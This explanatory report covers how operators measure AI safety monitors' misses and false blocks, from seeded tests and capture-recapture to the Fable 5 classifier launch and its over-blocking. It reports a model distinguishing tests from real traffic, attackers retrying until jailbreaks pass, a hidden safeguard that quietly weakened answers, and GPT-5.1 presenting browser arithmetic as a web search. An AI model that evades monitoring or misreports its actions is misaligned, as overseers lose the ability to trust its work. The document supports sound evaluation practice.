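A seeded test is a known harmful example that the operator places in the live stream to see whether the system catches it. Airport security does this with threat image projection, where software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener handles it like any other bag and then learns it was a test.

The catch rate *c* is the number of seeds caught divided by the number planted. If the system also made *k* confirmed catches in real traffic, the number of real misses is about

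*k*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

If Monitor A catches 90 of 100 seeds, its 90 real catches imply that it missed about 10 real cases. With only 100 seeds, the plausible range is about 5 to 19. Seeding 100 tests therefore seems to give an estimate of misses that 149,000 random audits could not reliably provide.

Seeding saves work by assuming that real harmful requests are as easy to catch as the seeds. If the monitor catches 90 real ones and that is only half of them, it has missed another 90, but the seeded test will still show a 90% catch rate. Operators often have plenty of past catches to use as seeds, but misses discovered in other ways are better, because past catches include only requests that the system could catch.

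Seeds should also pass through the whole system. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An AI judge scores the agent's conversations, and a separate gate passes or fails each one. In 100 generated conversations, a human reviewer found 23 defects, such as orders placed without clear confirmation, and the gate flagged none of them. The rule of three, applied to these 23 defects, gives an upper limit of 13% on the gate's catch rate.

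The judge had detected many problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220 because it blocked only for technical failures and a few fixed checks. Testing the judge alone would have made the system look much better. The defects were mostly service faults rather than dangerous misuse. The generated conversations also over-represented the kinds of defect the gate handled worst, so it would probably do somewhat better with real customers.

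An AI monitor might also recognise a seed as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but labelled only 5.4% of real traffic that way. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a figure of 5.1% for real conversations in which a model had rewritten only the final response. Seeds built from real conversations are therefore less likely to stand out than ones written from scratch. Seeds also make harmful items less rare, which may make human reviewers more alert than usual.

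### Comparing two channels

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a lake or forest by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and counting how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. An operator with two separate ways of finding abuse can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how much abuse there is in total.

Suppose an automated monitor finds 40 abusive accounts in a month, reports from outsiders lead to 20, and 10 accounts are on both lists. The monitor found half of the accounts that outsiders reported, so it probably finds about half of all abusive accounts. If its 40 accounts are half of the total, there are 80. In general,

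estimated total = (found by channel 1 × found by channel 2) / found by both.

The two lists contain 50 different accounts, so about 30 went unnoticed. With so little overlap, chance can change the estimate a lot. The estimated total would be 114 if 7 accounts had been on both lists, and 62 if 13 had been.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the main assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught. But abusers differ in how careful they are. Suppose the 80 accounts in the example all belong to careless people, and another 200 belong to people who avoid both channels. The counts would still be 40, 20 and 10, and the estimate would still be 80, although the true total would be 280. More generally, if both channels tend to catch the same easy cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

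The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor is good at recognising malware and outsiders mostly report fraud, the overlap will be small. Quick bans also reduce the overlap, because an account that the monitor bans within minutes has little time to harm anyone who would report it.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people independently checked 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 17, one more than they found between them. The true total could be higher, because both people read the same transcripts with the same instructions and could both have overlooked any defect that was not visible in the text. The estimate would be more reassuring if they had used different methods.

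Software engineers use capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for faults. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. Few AI developers have four independent ways of detecting the same abuse. They can at least record which method found each case, so that they don't lose track of the overlap when they merge the reports into a single list.

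### Searching old logs

After an incident, an operator knows what one of its misses looked like. It can search stored traffic for the same account, technique or wording, and count how often similar requests got through. It can also run a newer detector on everything the old one allowed.

Suppose a new detector flags 0.1% of Monitor A's harmless allowed requests and 6 of the 10 misses. Reviewers go through about 1,000 flags and confirm six misses. Six is then a minimum, and the estimated total is

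confirmed misses / the new detector's catch rate on old misses.

If that catch rate is 60%, the estimate is 10. But the operator will rarely know the catch rate. A rate measured on an ordinary test set is likely to be too high, because the old misses have already got past one detector, and the two detectors may miss the same kinds of cases. If the rate on the test set is 90%, the estimate is only about seven.

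A search based on an incident finds only cases that resemble it, and only in logs the operator still has. Under a 30-day limit like Anthropic's, most of the relevant traffic would be gone if the harm came to light after two months. The results also make the past look worse, because a better detector adds misses to last year's total. The operator should apply the same detector to this year's traffic before deciding whether the system has improved.

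A retrospective search can find a kind of failure that nobody was counting. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a web search, and OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model. Williams and colleagues later replayed conversations from the previous model with GPT-5.1 writing the next response, and had an automated auditor look for new problems. The audit would have found the behaviour before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

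### When reviewers and judges make mistakes

The examples so far hold only if reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only half, a clean audit of 10,000 requests is compatible with up to about 600 misses instead of 300. An operator that cannot pay for thousands of hours of reading may use an AI judge, which will also flag some harmless requests.

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such errors in medical screening. With catch rate *c*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, a judge will flag a share

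*p* = *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

Solving for *b*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for AI judges, gives the corrected share:

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

When harm is common, the correction can be large and useful. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that flags 10% of conversations but catches only 20% of defects. If the gate never flags a good conversation, the true defect rate is 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 33%.

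When harm is rare, almost everything the judge flags is harmless, and the correction subtracts the false-positive rate from a nearly equal flag rate. Suppose a judge with Monitor A's error rates reads all one million requests and flags 0.509% of them. If the operator enters a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the formula gives the right answer of about 100 harmful requests. Entering 0.49% gives about 212, and entering 0.51% gives a negative number. To measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points, the operator would need about 1.9 million requests known to be harmless, nearly twice as many as the service receives.

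*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) ran into this problem when it used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's false-positive rate was 3.2%, so whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected share would have been negative, and the researchers set it to zero. A safety team that did the same would report no misses when its judge was too imprecise to measure them.

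*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable if the judge flags harmful requests only slightly more often than harmless ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the judge flags nothing, there is nothing to correct, so the formula could not recover any of the 23 defects that the human reviewer found when Zhang and colleagues' gate flagged none.

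The practical solution is to have people check everything the judge flags. If they reject every false positive, *f* is zero and the estimate is the confirmed share divided by the judge's catch rate on misses. That catch rate is still uncertain, but the operator no longer needs to know the judge's false-positive rate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

### What red-team results add

Red-teamers are people, or increasingly models, who try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. When they succeed, they prove that a particular kind of miss is possible and show how much effort it took. Repeating the same attacks after a fix shows whether the fix works on them. Red-teaming doesn't measure the share of harmful live requests that get through, because red-teamers choose attempts that are likely to succeed, informative or severe, rather than typical ones.

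A test on difficult cases may not predict whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting misbehaviour in new GPT-5-series models. One used OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave, and the other replayed a random sample of ordinary conversations. For behaviours that the challenging prompts covered and whose real frequency changed by at least half, the prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. The study measured how often models misbehaved, not how often monitors missed it, but a monitor's test set has the same weakness if it consists of hand-picked attacks.

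The red team's results can't be reweighted the way the score bands were. Li and colleagues extend their method to cases where test inputs differ from live ones, but the tester has to know how much more common each kind of input is in the test than in deployment. Nobody knows this for attacks, because past logs contain few or no examples of a newly discovered technique, which may be widespread a week later.

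Attackers also respond to the monitor. If a technique gets past it in 2% of attempts, a red team might report a catch rate of 98%, but someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Those who succeed will reuse whatever worked. Pramod and colleagues say their benchmark results probably overstate real safety because adversaries can come up with attacks that the test set doesn't include. But a team of experts may get through much more often than the average person who misuses a chatbot, so red-team results can also understate the live catch rate.

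### Estimating very rare failures

Replaying ordinary conversations also has limits. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Where the method works, its typical error is a factor of 1.5, but some errors are far larger. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of the calculator behaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 behaviours tracked for that model, the predictions were on average no better than assuming that nothing would change.

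Several recent methods try to estimate rarer failures without waiting for them to occur. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that looks safe after ten tries may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses such probabilities from a small set of prompts to predict the risk of harmful answers when users send many more.

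*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples responses from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure by how likely the original model was to produce that response, relative to the altered one. This works on the same principle as auditing suspicious requests more heavily and has the same weakness, since the altered model may rarely fail in some of the ways the original does. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in failure.

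These methods could matter at the scale of a large AI service. With a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen repeatedly. But they estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, which is only part of the number of live misses. For each kind of prompt, the expected number of misses is

number of such prompts × chance that the model produces something harmful × chance that the monitor misses it.

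The number of prompts has to come from live traffic and can change as soon as attackers learn something new. The monitor's chance of missing the harm has to come from responses that are actually harmful. Its average miss rate may be far too low an estimate of that chance, because a strange response that the model produces once in a million tries may be just as unfamiliar to the monitor.

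## How are false blocks counted, and who bears them?

A false block leaves a record, which makes it easier to count than a harmful miss. Monitor A flagged about 5,090 requests, and its operator can read any of them. About 5,000 were harmless, so even a small sample will contain many false blocks. It is harder to decide which blocks count as false and to find out whose work they interrupted.

### Forms of false block

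A wrong flag can lead to a refusal, a fallback to a weaker model, a secretly weakened answer, a delay or a suspended account. An operator that counts only refusals can reduce its measured false-block rate to zero by replacing refusals with fallbacks, even if its classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

Fable 5 shows how much it can matter whether a block leads to a fallback or a refusal. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% with fallbacks and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Fallbacks can have lowered the score by at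 most 7 percentage points, while refusals lowered it by another 37 or 38.

Fallbacks may lower pass rates more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Part of the gap may come from differences between the tasks, since the classifiers flagged science questions.

A refusal can also stop more than one request. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test, found that Claude Code returned an error when the classifier blocked a question. If the blocked agent is working for another agent, that error can halt the whole session.

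Secretly weakened answers are the hardest to count from outside, because people who don't know about them can't complain. Delays include waiting for a reviewer's approval or for the developer to vet an account. A wrongful suspension blocks everything the person would have asked, so an operator should count suspensions separately and record how long each one lasted.

### Mistakes and intended blocks

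A model may refuse to help a security engineer break into a client's network, even though the client hired her to do it. If the developer's written policy prohibits such help, the classifier has made no mistake. This is a policy-intended block, in which the system stops a legitimate request because the policy covers it.

When Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Help is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders can use it.

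| Category | Example | What a block of a legitimate request means |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Getting past antivirus software | Policy-intended block |
| High-risk dual use | Attacking a client's network to test it | Policy-intended block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Usually the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | False block |

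The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, but they are hard to classify because it chose to accept them without objecting to the requests themselves. It makes sense to count them as false blocks but list them separately, because they need a different remedy. A developer can narrow the margin by raising the threshold for blocking. If the classifier gives a harmless request a very high suspicion score, a slightly higher threshold won't help, and the developer has to retrain the classifier. An intended block will continue until the developer changes the policy or exempts vetted users.

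A developer could remove most of its false blocks from the count by widening its policy so that they count as intended blocks, but users would still not get their answers. An operator should therefore publish the number of intended blocks next to the number of false blocks.

### Expert review of blocked requests

The most direct way to measure false blocks is to draw a random sample of blocked requests and ask specialists whether each one was harmful, legitimate but covered by the policy, or blocked by mistake. So far, all 5,000 of Monitor A's harmless flags have counted as false blocks, but suppose its policy covers some of them. Specialists review a random sample of 400 of the 5,090 flagged requests and judge that 8 were harmful, 92 were legitimate but covered by the policy, and 300 were blocked by mistake. Since 75% of the sample was blocked by mistake, the estimated total is about 3,800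 false blocks, with a plausible range of 3,600 to 4,000. This estimate takes 400 reviews, compared with the roughly 149,000 the operator needed to rule out more than 20 misses.

The specialists reading a request can't see the person's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that sophisticated attackers present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Two specialists may therefore disagree about the same request, and the operator should measure how often they do. Mixing allowed requests into the sample also helps, because the specialists then don't know which ones the system stopped.

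Reviewers also need access to the text. Reducing false positives is another of the reasons Anthropic gives for its 30-day retention of traffic.

A sample of blocked requests can't show how likely a particular group is to be blocked. If 60 of 300 wrongly blocked requests in the sample concern chemistry, chemists might be facing a minor nuisance or losing most of their access. To find out, the operator also needs to know how many harmless chemistry requests the system received.

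### Benign test sets

A developer can also send the system requests known to be harmless and count how many it blocks. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. For OR-Bench (2024), Cui and colleagues used language models to rewrite harmful requests as 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious. OR-Bench also includes openly toxic prompts, because otherwise a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. FalseReject (2025) has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, with suggested answers that developers can use for training.

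These sets are good at finding models that overreact to alarming words. Like a red team's attacks, the prompts are hand-picked, so they are less useful for predicting how many blocks real users will face. Developers can also train on public sets, after which a low refusal rate may not carry over to new questions. A set built around alarming words would not have predicted one of Fable 5's false alarms, on a question about natural selection in giraffes.

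Benign test prompts, like seeded tests, have to pass through the whole system, including its classifiers. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model behind Fable 5 very rarely refused benign requests in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias. The biology classifier could still block nearly every biology question, because it can stop a request the model would have answered.

### Appeals

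When an operator lets people contest a block, it confirms a mistake each time an appeal succeeds. But the number of successful appeals can be far lower than the number of mistakes. Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, 200 of them wrongly. Only 20 of the wrongly suspended users appeal, along with 30 users who broke the rules. The operator restores 15 accounts, all of them wrongly suspended.

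The operator could report that it reversed 1.5% of its suspensions (15 of 1,000), or that 30% of appeals succeeded (15 of 50). The true error rate is 20%. The first figure is too low because most wrongly suspended users never appealed, and the second is too high because those users were still more likely to appeal than rule-breakers were. If rule-breakers had been more likely to appeal, the second figure could have been too low. The operator can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of uncontested suspensions in the same way it reviews appeals.

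Many people who run into a false block don't appeal, because they have no decision to contest or find it easier to leave. Someone who gets a fallback answer, for example, has no refusal to contest, even if the answer is worse. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for security gaps in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several business days, handing over identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He used an openly available model instead, so appeal statistics would not include him.

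His post also shows why complaints need to be sorted into mistaken and intended blocks before anyone counts them. Anthropic lists fixing a simple flaw as a benign use for Fable 5, so blocking it would be a mistake by the company's own standard. He also complains that Claude won't help him check whether attackers could adapt published exploit code for use against his services. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, so that block would be intended. He doesn't name the model, so the Fable 5 list may not apply exactly.

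### What an average hides

Monitor A wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Suppose that about 980,000 of those requests are in English and 20,000 are in Swahili. Suppose also that the monitor saw little Swahili in training, and that it wrongly flags 0.3% of the English requests and 10.3% of the Swahili ones. The overall rate is still 0.5%. If errors are independent, someone who sends ten harmless requests has a 3% chance of at least one false block in English and a 66% chance in Swahili.

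Fallback rates can differ even more between professions. If biologists accounted for 3% of all sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a fallback, while 1% of everyone else's did, the overall rate would be about 4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5% for Fable 5.

In benchmark tests, refusals and fallbacks were concentrated in science and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond dropped steeply, but its score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%. Vals AI also found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions.

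An operator should break down its false-positive rate by field, language and type of customer, and report the highest rate next to the average. It also has to give the number of requests in each group, because a rate of 20% means little if the group made only five requests.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The company later acknowledged that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. According to Anthropic's launch post, fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions across all these areas combined.

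Anthropic's first reason is that it believes Fable 5 without safeguards could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. In one test, six PhD-level biologists, each working with an expert in language models, designed a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Six teams are a small sample, but Anthropic considered this its strongest single sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise. It judged that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, though less clearly than earlier models.

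Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with research that looks legitimate. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access to the model by weeks or months. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic adds that blocking a wide margin around harmful requests also limits the damage from jailbreaks, since many of them unlock only requests inside that margin. For cybersecurity, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

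Users objected that the classifiers stopped work with no plausible connection to an attack. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that Fable 5 was refusing customers' harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model, although Fable 5 soon answered the same question normally. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who found that Fable 5 rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

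The complaints about security work are the stronger evidence of classifier errors, since Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. Anthropic had warned users to expect such errors. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company a month earlier and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### An intended block seen from outside

The informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a public set of academic exam questions. Each of the 120 questions was sent to Fable 5 in a separate session, and Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the questions alone did not cause the blocks.

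| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Anthropic had decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to another model. All 43 blocks were in biology, chemistry or medicine, so many of them, and possibly all, were intended under that policy. The test presents the 36% as a false-positive rate, which is a natural reading from the outside because a question about giraffes is plainly harmless.

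The result still shows that the policy stopped ordinary coursework, whatever the blocks are called. It can't show how well the classifier followed the policy, because that would require knowing whether Anthropic meant to block each question. Anthropic has described its launch policy as deliberate and the resulting blocks as false positives, so its wording doesn't settle which blocks it intended.

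The 36% also depends on the choice of subjects. The rate would have been zero with only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and 100% with only high-school biology. The test's report presents as a key finding that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The computer security result doesn't show that the cybersecurity classifier was lenient, since Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its cybersecurity questions. The classifier may react mainly to requests for practical work, while the MMLU questions test knowledge. The report acknowledges that its results are a snapshot, and Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time.

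### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. It made the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic's original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods such as modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

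This estimate is a share of traffic affected by one safeguard, so it can't be compared with the 5% figure, which counts sessions. The fallback figure excludes these cases because no fallback took place. The estimate also obscures how heavily the safeguard affects a few customers. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they receive. AI developers probably send more than average, which would make that share smaller.

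Anthropic wanted a safeguard that would avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable protection. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement explaining why it chose a hidden one. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to produce very few false positives. That is a real advantage, but nobody outside the company could have checked the claim, because the people affected would not have known they were.

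Critics objected for different reasons. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. A more accurate classifier would not have resolved Howard's or Ball's objections, which were to the policy itself.

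Anthropic reversed course within about a day of the launch, apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. This would let users see and report false positives, but a spokesperson warned that users might get more of them while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

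Evaluators could still easily overlook visible fallbacks. Claude Code recorded a model switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Some evaluators published scores that combined both models, while others separated them or counted refusals as failures. A combined score reflects what users of the apps receive, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5's own capability.

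### The August update and Fable 5.1

After the three-week suspension, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra cybersecurity classifier that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak Amazon had reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, but did not publish how many more.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions, biology lessons and more clinical tasks. Flagged requests went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

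Like the launch figure, the 85% covers correct catches and intended blocks as well as mistakes. Some of the drop came from a narrower policy and some from a classifier that followed it better, and Anthropic did not separate the two. A student whose giraffe question now gets an answer benefits either way, but only the part that came from the better classifier is evidence that it makes fewer mistakes.

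Anthropic also gave no miss rate from before or after the update. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The published figure would be an 85% drop whether the new classifier still catches all 10 harmful requests or catches only 6 and lets the other four through.

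The update changed little for many professional biologists. Fable 5 still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The safeguards still most often stopped the people who could benefit most from the model's abilities in these fields. Anthropic proposed giving vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions.

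Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, states that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Life scientists can apply through a verification programme for access to Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic also now allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, so some requests that were previously blocked on purpose are now allowed.

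## How should misses be traded against false blocks?

An operator can usually catch more harmful requests if it accepts more false blocks. Monitor A catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Suppose the operator could replace it with Monitor B (not the one in the hospital example), which catches 98% and wrongly flags 3%. In the same million requests, 100 of them harmful, Monitor B would miss 2 harmful requests instead of 10 but wrongly block about 30,000 harmless ones instead of 5,000. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block.

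### The ROC curve

Most classifiers give each request a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the system flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between these corners. A better classifier's curve passes closer to the top left corner, where the system would catch every harmful request with no false blocks.

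Monitors A and B are two points on this graph. They could be one classifier at two thresholds or two different classifiers. Their positions don't depend on the base rate or on how serious each kind of error is, which is useful because operators seldom know either exactly. But Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the graph alone is enough to choose a classifier only if one is better everywhere. Monitor A has fewer false blocks but more misses than Monitor B, so the operator also needs to know how serious each kind of error is.

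### The expected-cost rule

Write *F* for the cost of a false block, *M* for the cost of a miss, and *p* for the probability that a particular request is harmful. Blocking the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*)*F*. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is *pM*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

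which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The right threshold for blocking depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If a miss is as bad as 999 false blocks, the system should block any request that has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Of the requests right at that threshold, 999 in every 1,000 are harmless, and blocking them is as bad on average as allowing them. An operator that considers a miss this bad should therefore expect most of its blocks to be mistakes.

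Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* traces this reasoning to a model by Pauker and Kassirer. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula, with the harm of treating a healthy person in place of *F* and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of *M*.

An operator that uses severity bands needs a value of *M*, and therefore a threshold, for each band. If a minor miss is as bad as nine false blocks, the threshold for minor harms is 10%. If a serious miss is as bad as 9,999 false blocks, the threshold for serious harms is 0.01%.

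The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule for a calibrated model, meaning that 1% of the requests with a score of 1% are harmful, and so on for every score. A classifier calibrated on a test set that is half harmful will give scores far too high for live traffic. If it rates a request as 99% likely to be harmful, the real probability at Monitor A's base rate is only about 1%. The operator should still block that request if a miss is as bad as 999 false blocks, but it would be wrong to suspend the user's account as if the request were almost certainly harmful.

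### When Monitor B is worth having

Monitor B has 8 fewer misses than Monitor A but about 25,000 more false blocks. It is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 3,125 false blocks (25,000 / 8). If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, Monitor B would have 0.8 fewer misses on average and the same number of extra false blocks, so a miss would have to be worse than about 31,250 false blocks.

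Provost and Fawcett give the general formula. Two points on the ROC graph have the same expected cost when

rise in catch rate / rise in false-positive rate = (*F* × share harmless) / (*M* × share harmful).

From Monitor A to Monitor B, the catch rate rises by 8 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 2.5, so the left side is 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. There are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, and 9,999 / 3.2 is again about 3,125.

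The same calculation shows when the operator should use no monitor or block everything. The table gives the range in which each option does the least total harm, expressed as the number of false blocks that are as bad as one miss.

| Cheapest option | 100 harmful requests per million | 10 harmful requests per million |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | below 56 | below 556 |
| Monitor A | 56 to 3,125 | 556 to 31,250 |
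| Monitor B | 3,125 to 485,000 | 31,250 to 4.85 million |
| Block everything | above 485,000 | above 4.85 million |

An error in the base rate shifts these boundaries as much as an equal error in the costs. If a random audit can't distinguish 100 harmful requests from 400, the operator can't tell whether the break-even ratio is 3,125 or about 780.

Monitor B catches eight more harmful requests than Monitor A but causes 25,000 more false blocks, or 3,125 for each extra catch. Its average of about 306 false blocks per catch can make it look better than it is, because that average includes the 90 requests Monitor A already catches at about 56 false blocks each. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, Monitor A's errors are as bad as 15,000 false blocks (10 × 1,000 + 5,000), and Monitor B's are as bad as 32,000 (2 × 1,000 + 30,000).

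### Fixed budgets

Many operators avoid deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Instead, they set a limit on false positives and choose whichever threshold or classifier catches the most harm within it, which Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. The operator would choose Monitor A with a limit of 0.5% and Monitor B with a limit of 3%. With a limit of 1%, it could send a random fifth of its traffic to Monitor B and the rest to Monitor A, and catch 91.6% of harmful requests.

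A budget makes sense when something is in short supply, such as reviewers' time. If reviewers can open 6,000 flags, they can handle Monitor A's 5,090 but not Monitor B's 30,100, however harmful a miss is. Pramod and colleagues tie the threshold to review capacity for this reason. Automatic blocking has no such limit, because blocking one request doesn't reduce the capacity to block another. Flores and colleagues make this distinction between independent decisions and a fixed quota, and recommend different measures for each.

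The drawback of a budget is that it stays the same whatever the stakes. An operator with a 3% limit will use Monitor B whether the traffic contains 100 harmful requests or 10, and whether they concern spam or nerve agents. The operator has still given misses a weight relative to false blocks, but without stating it.

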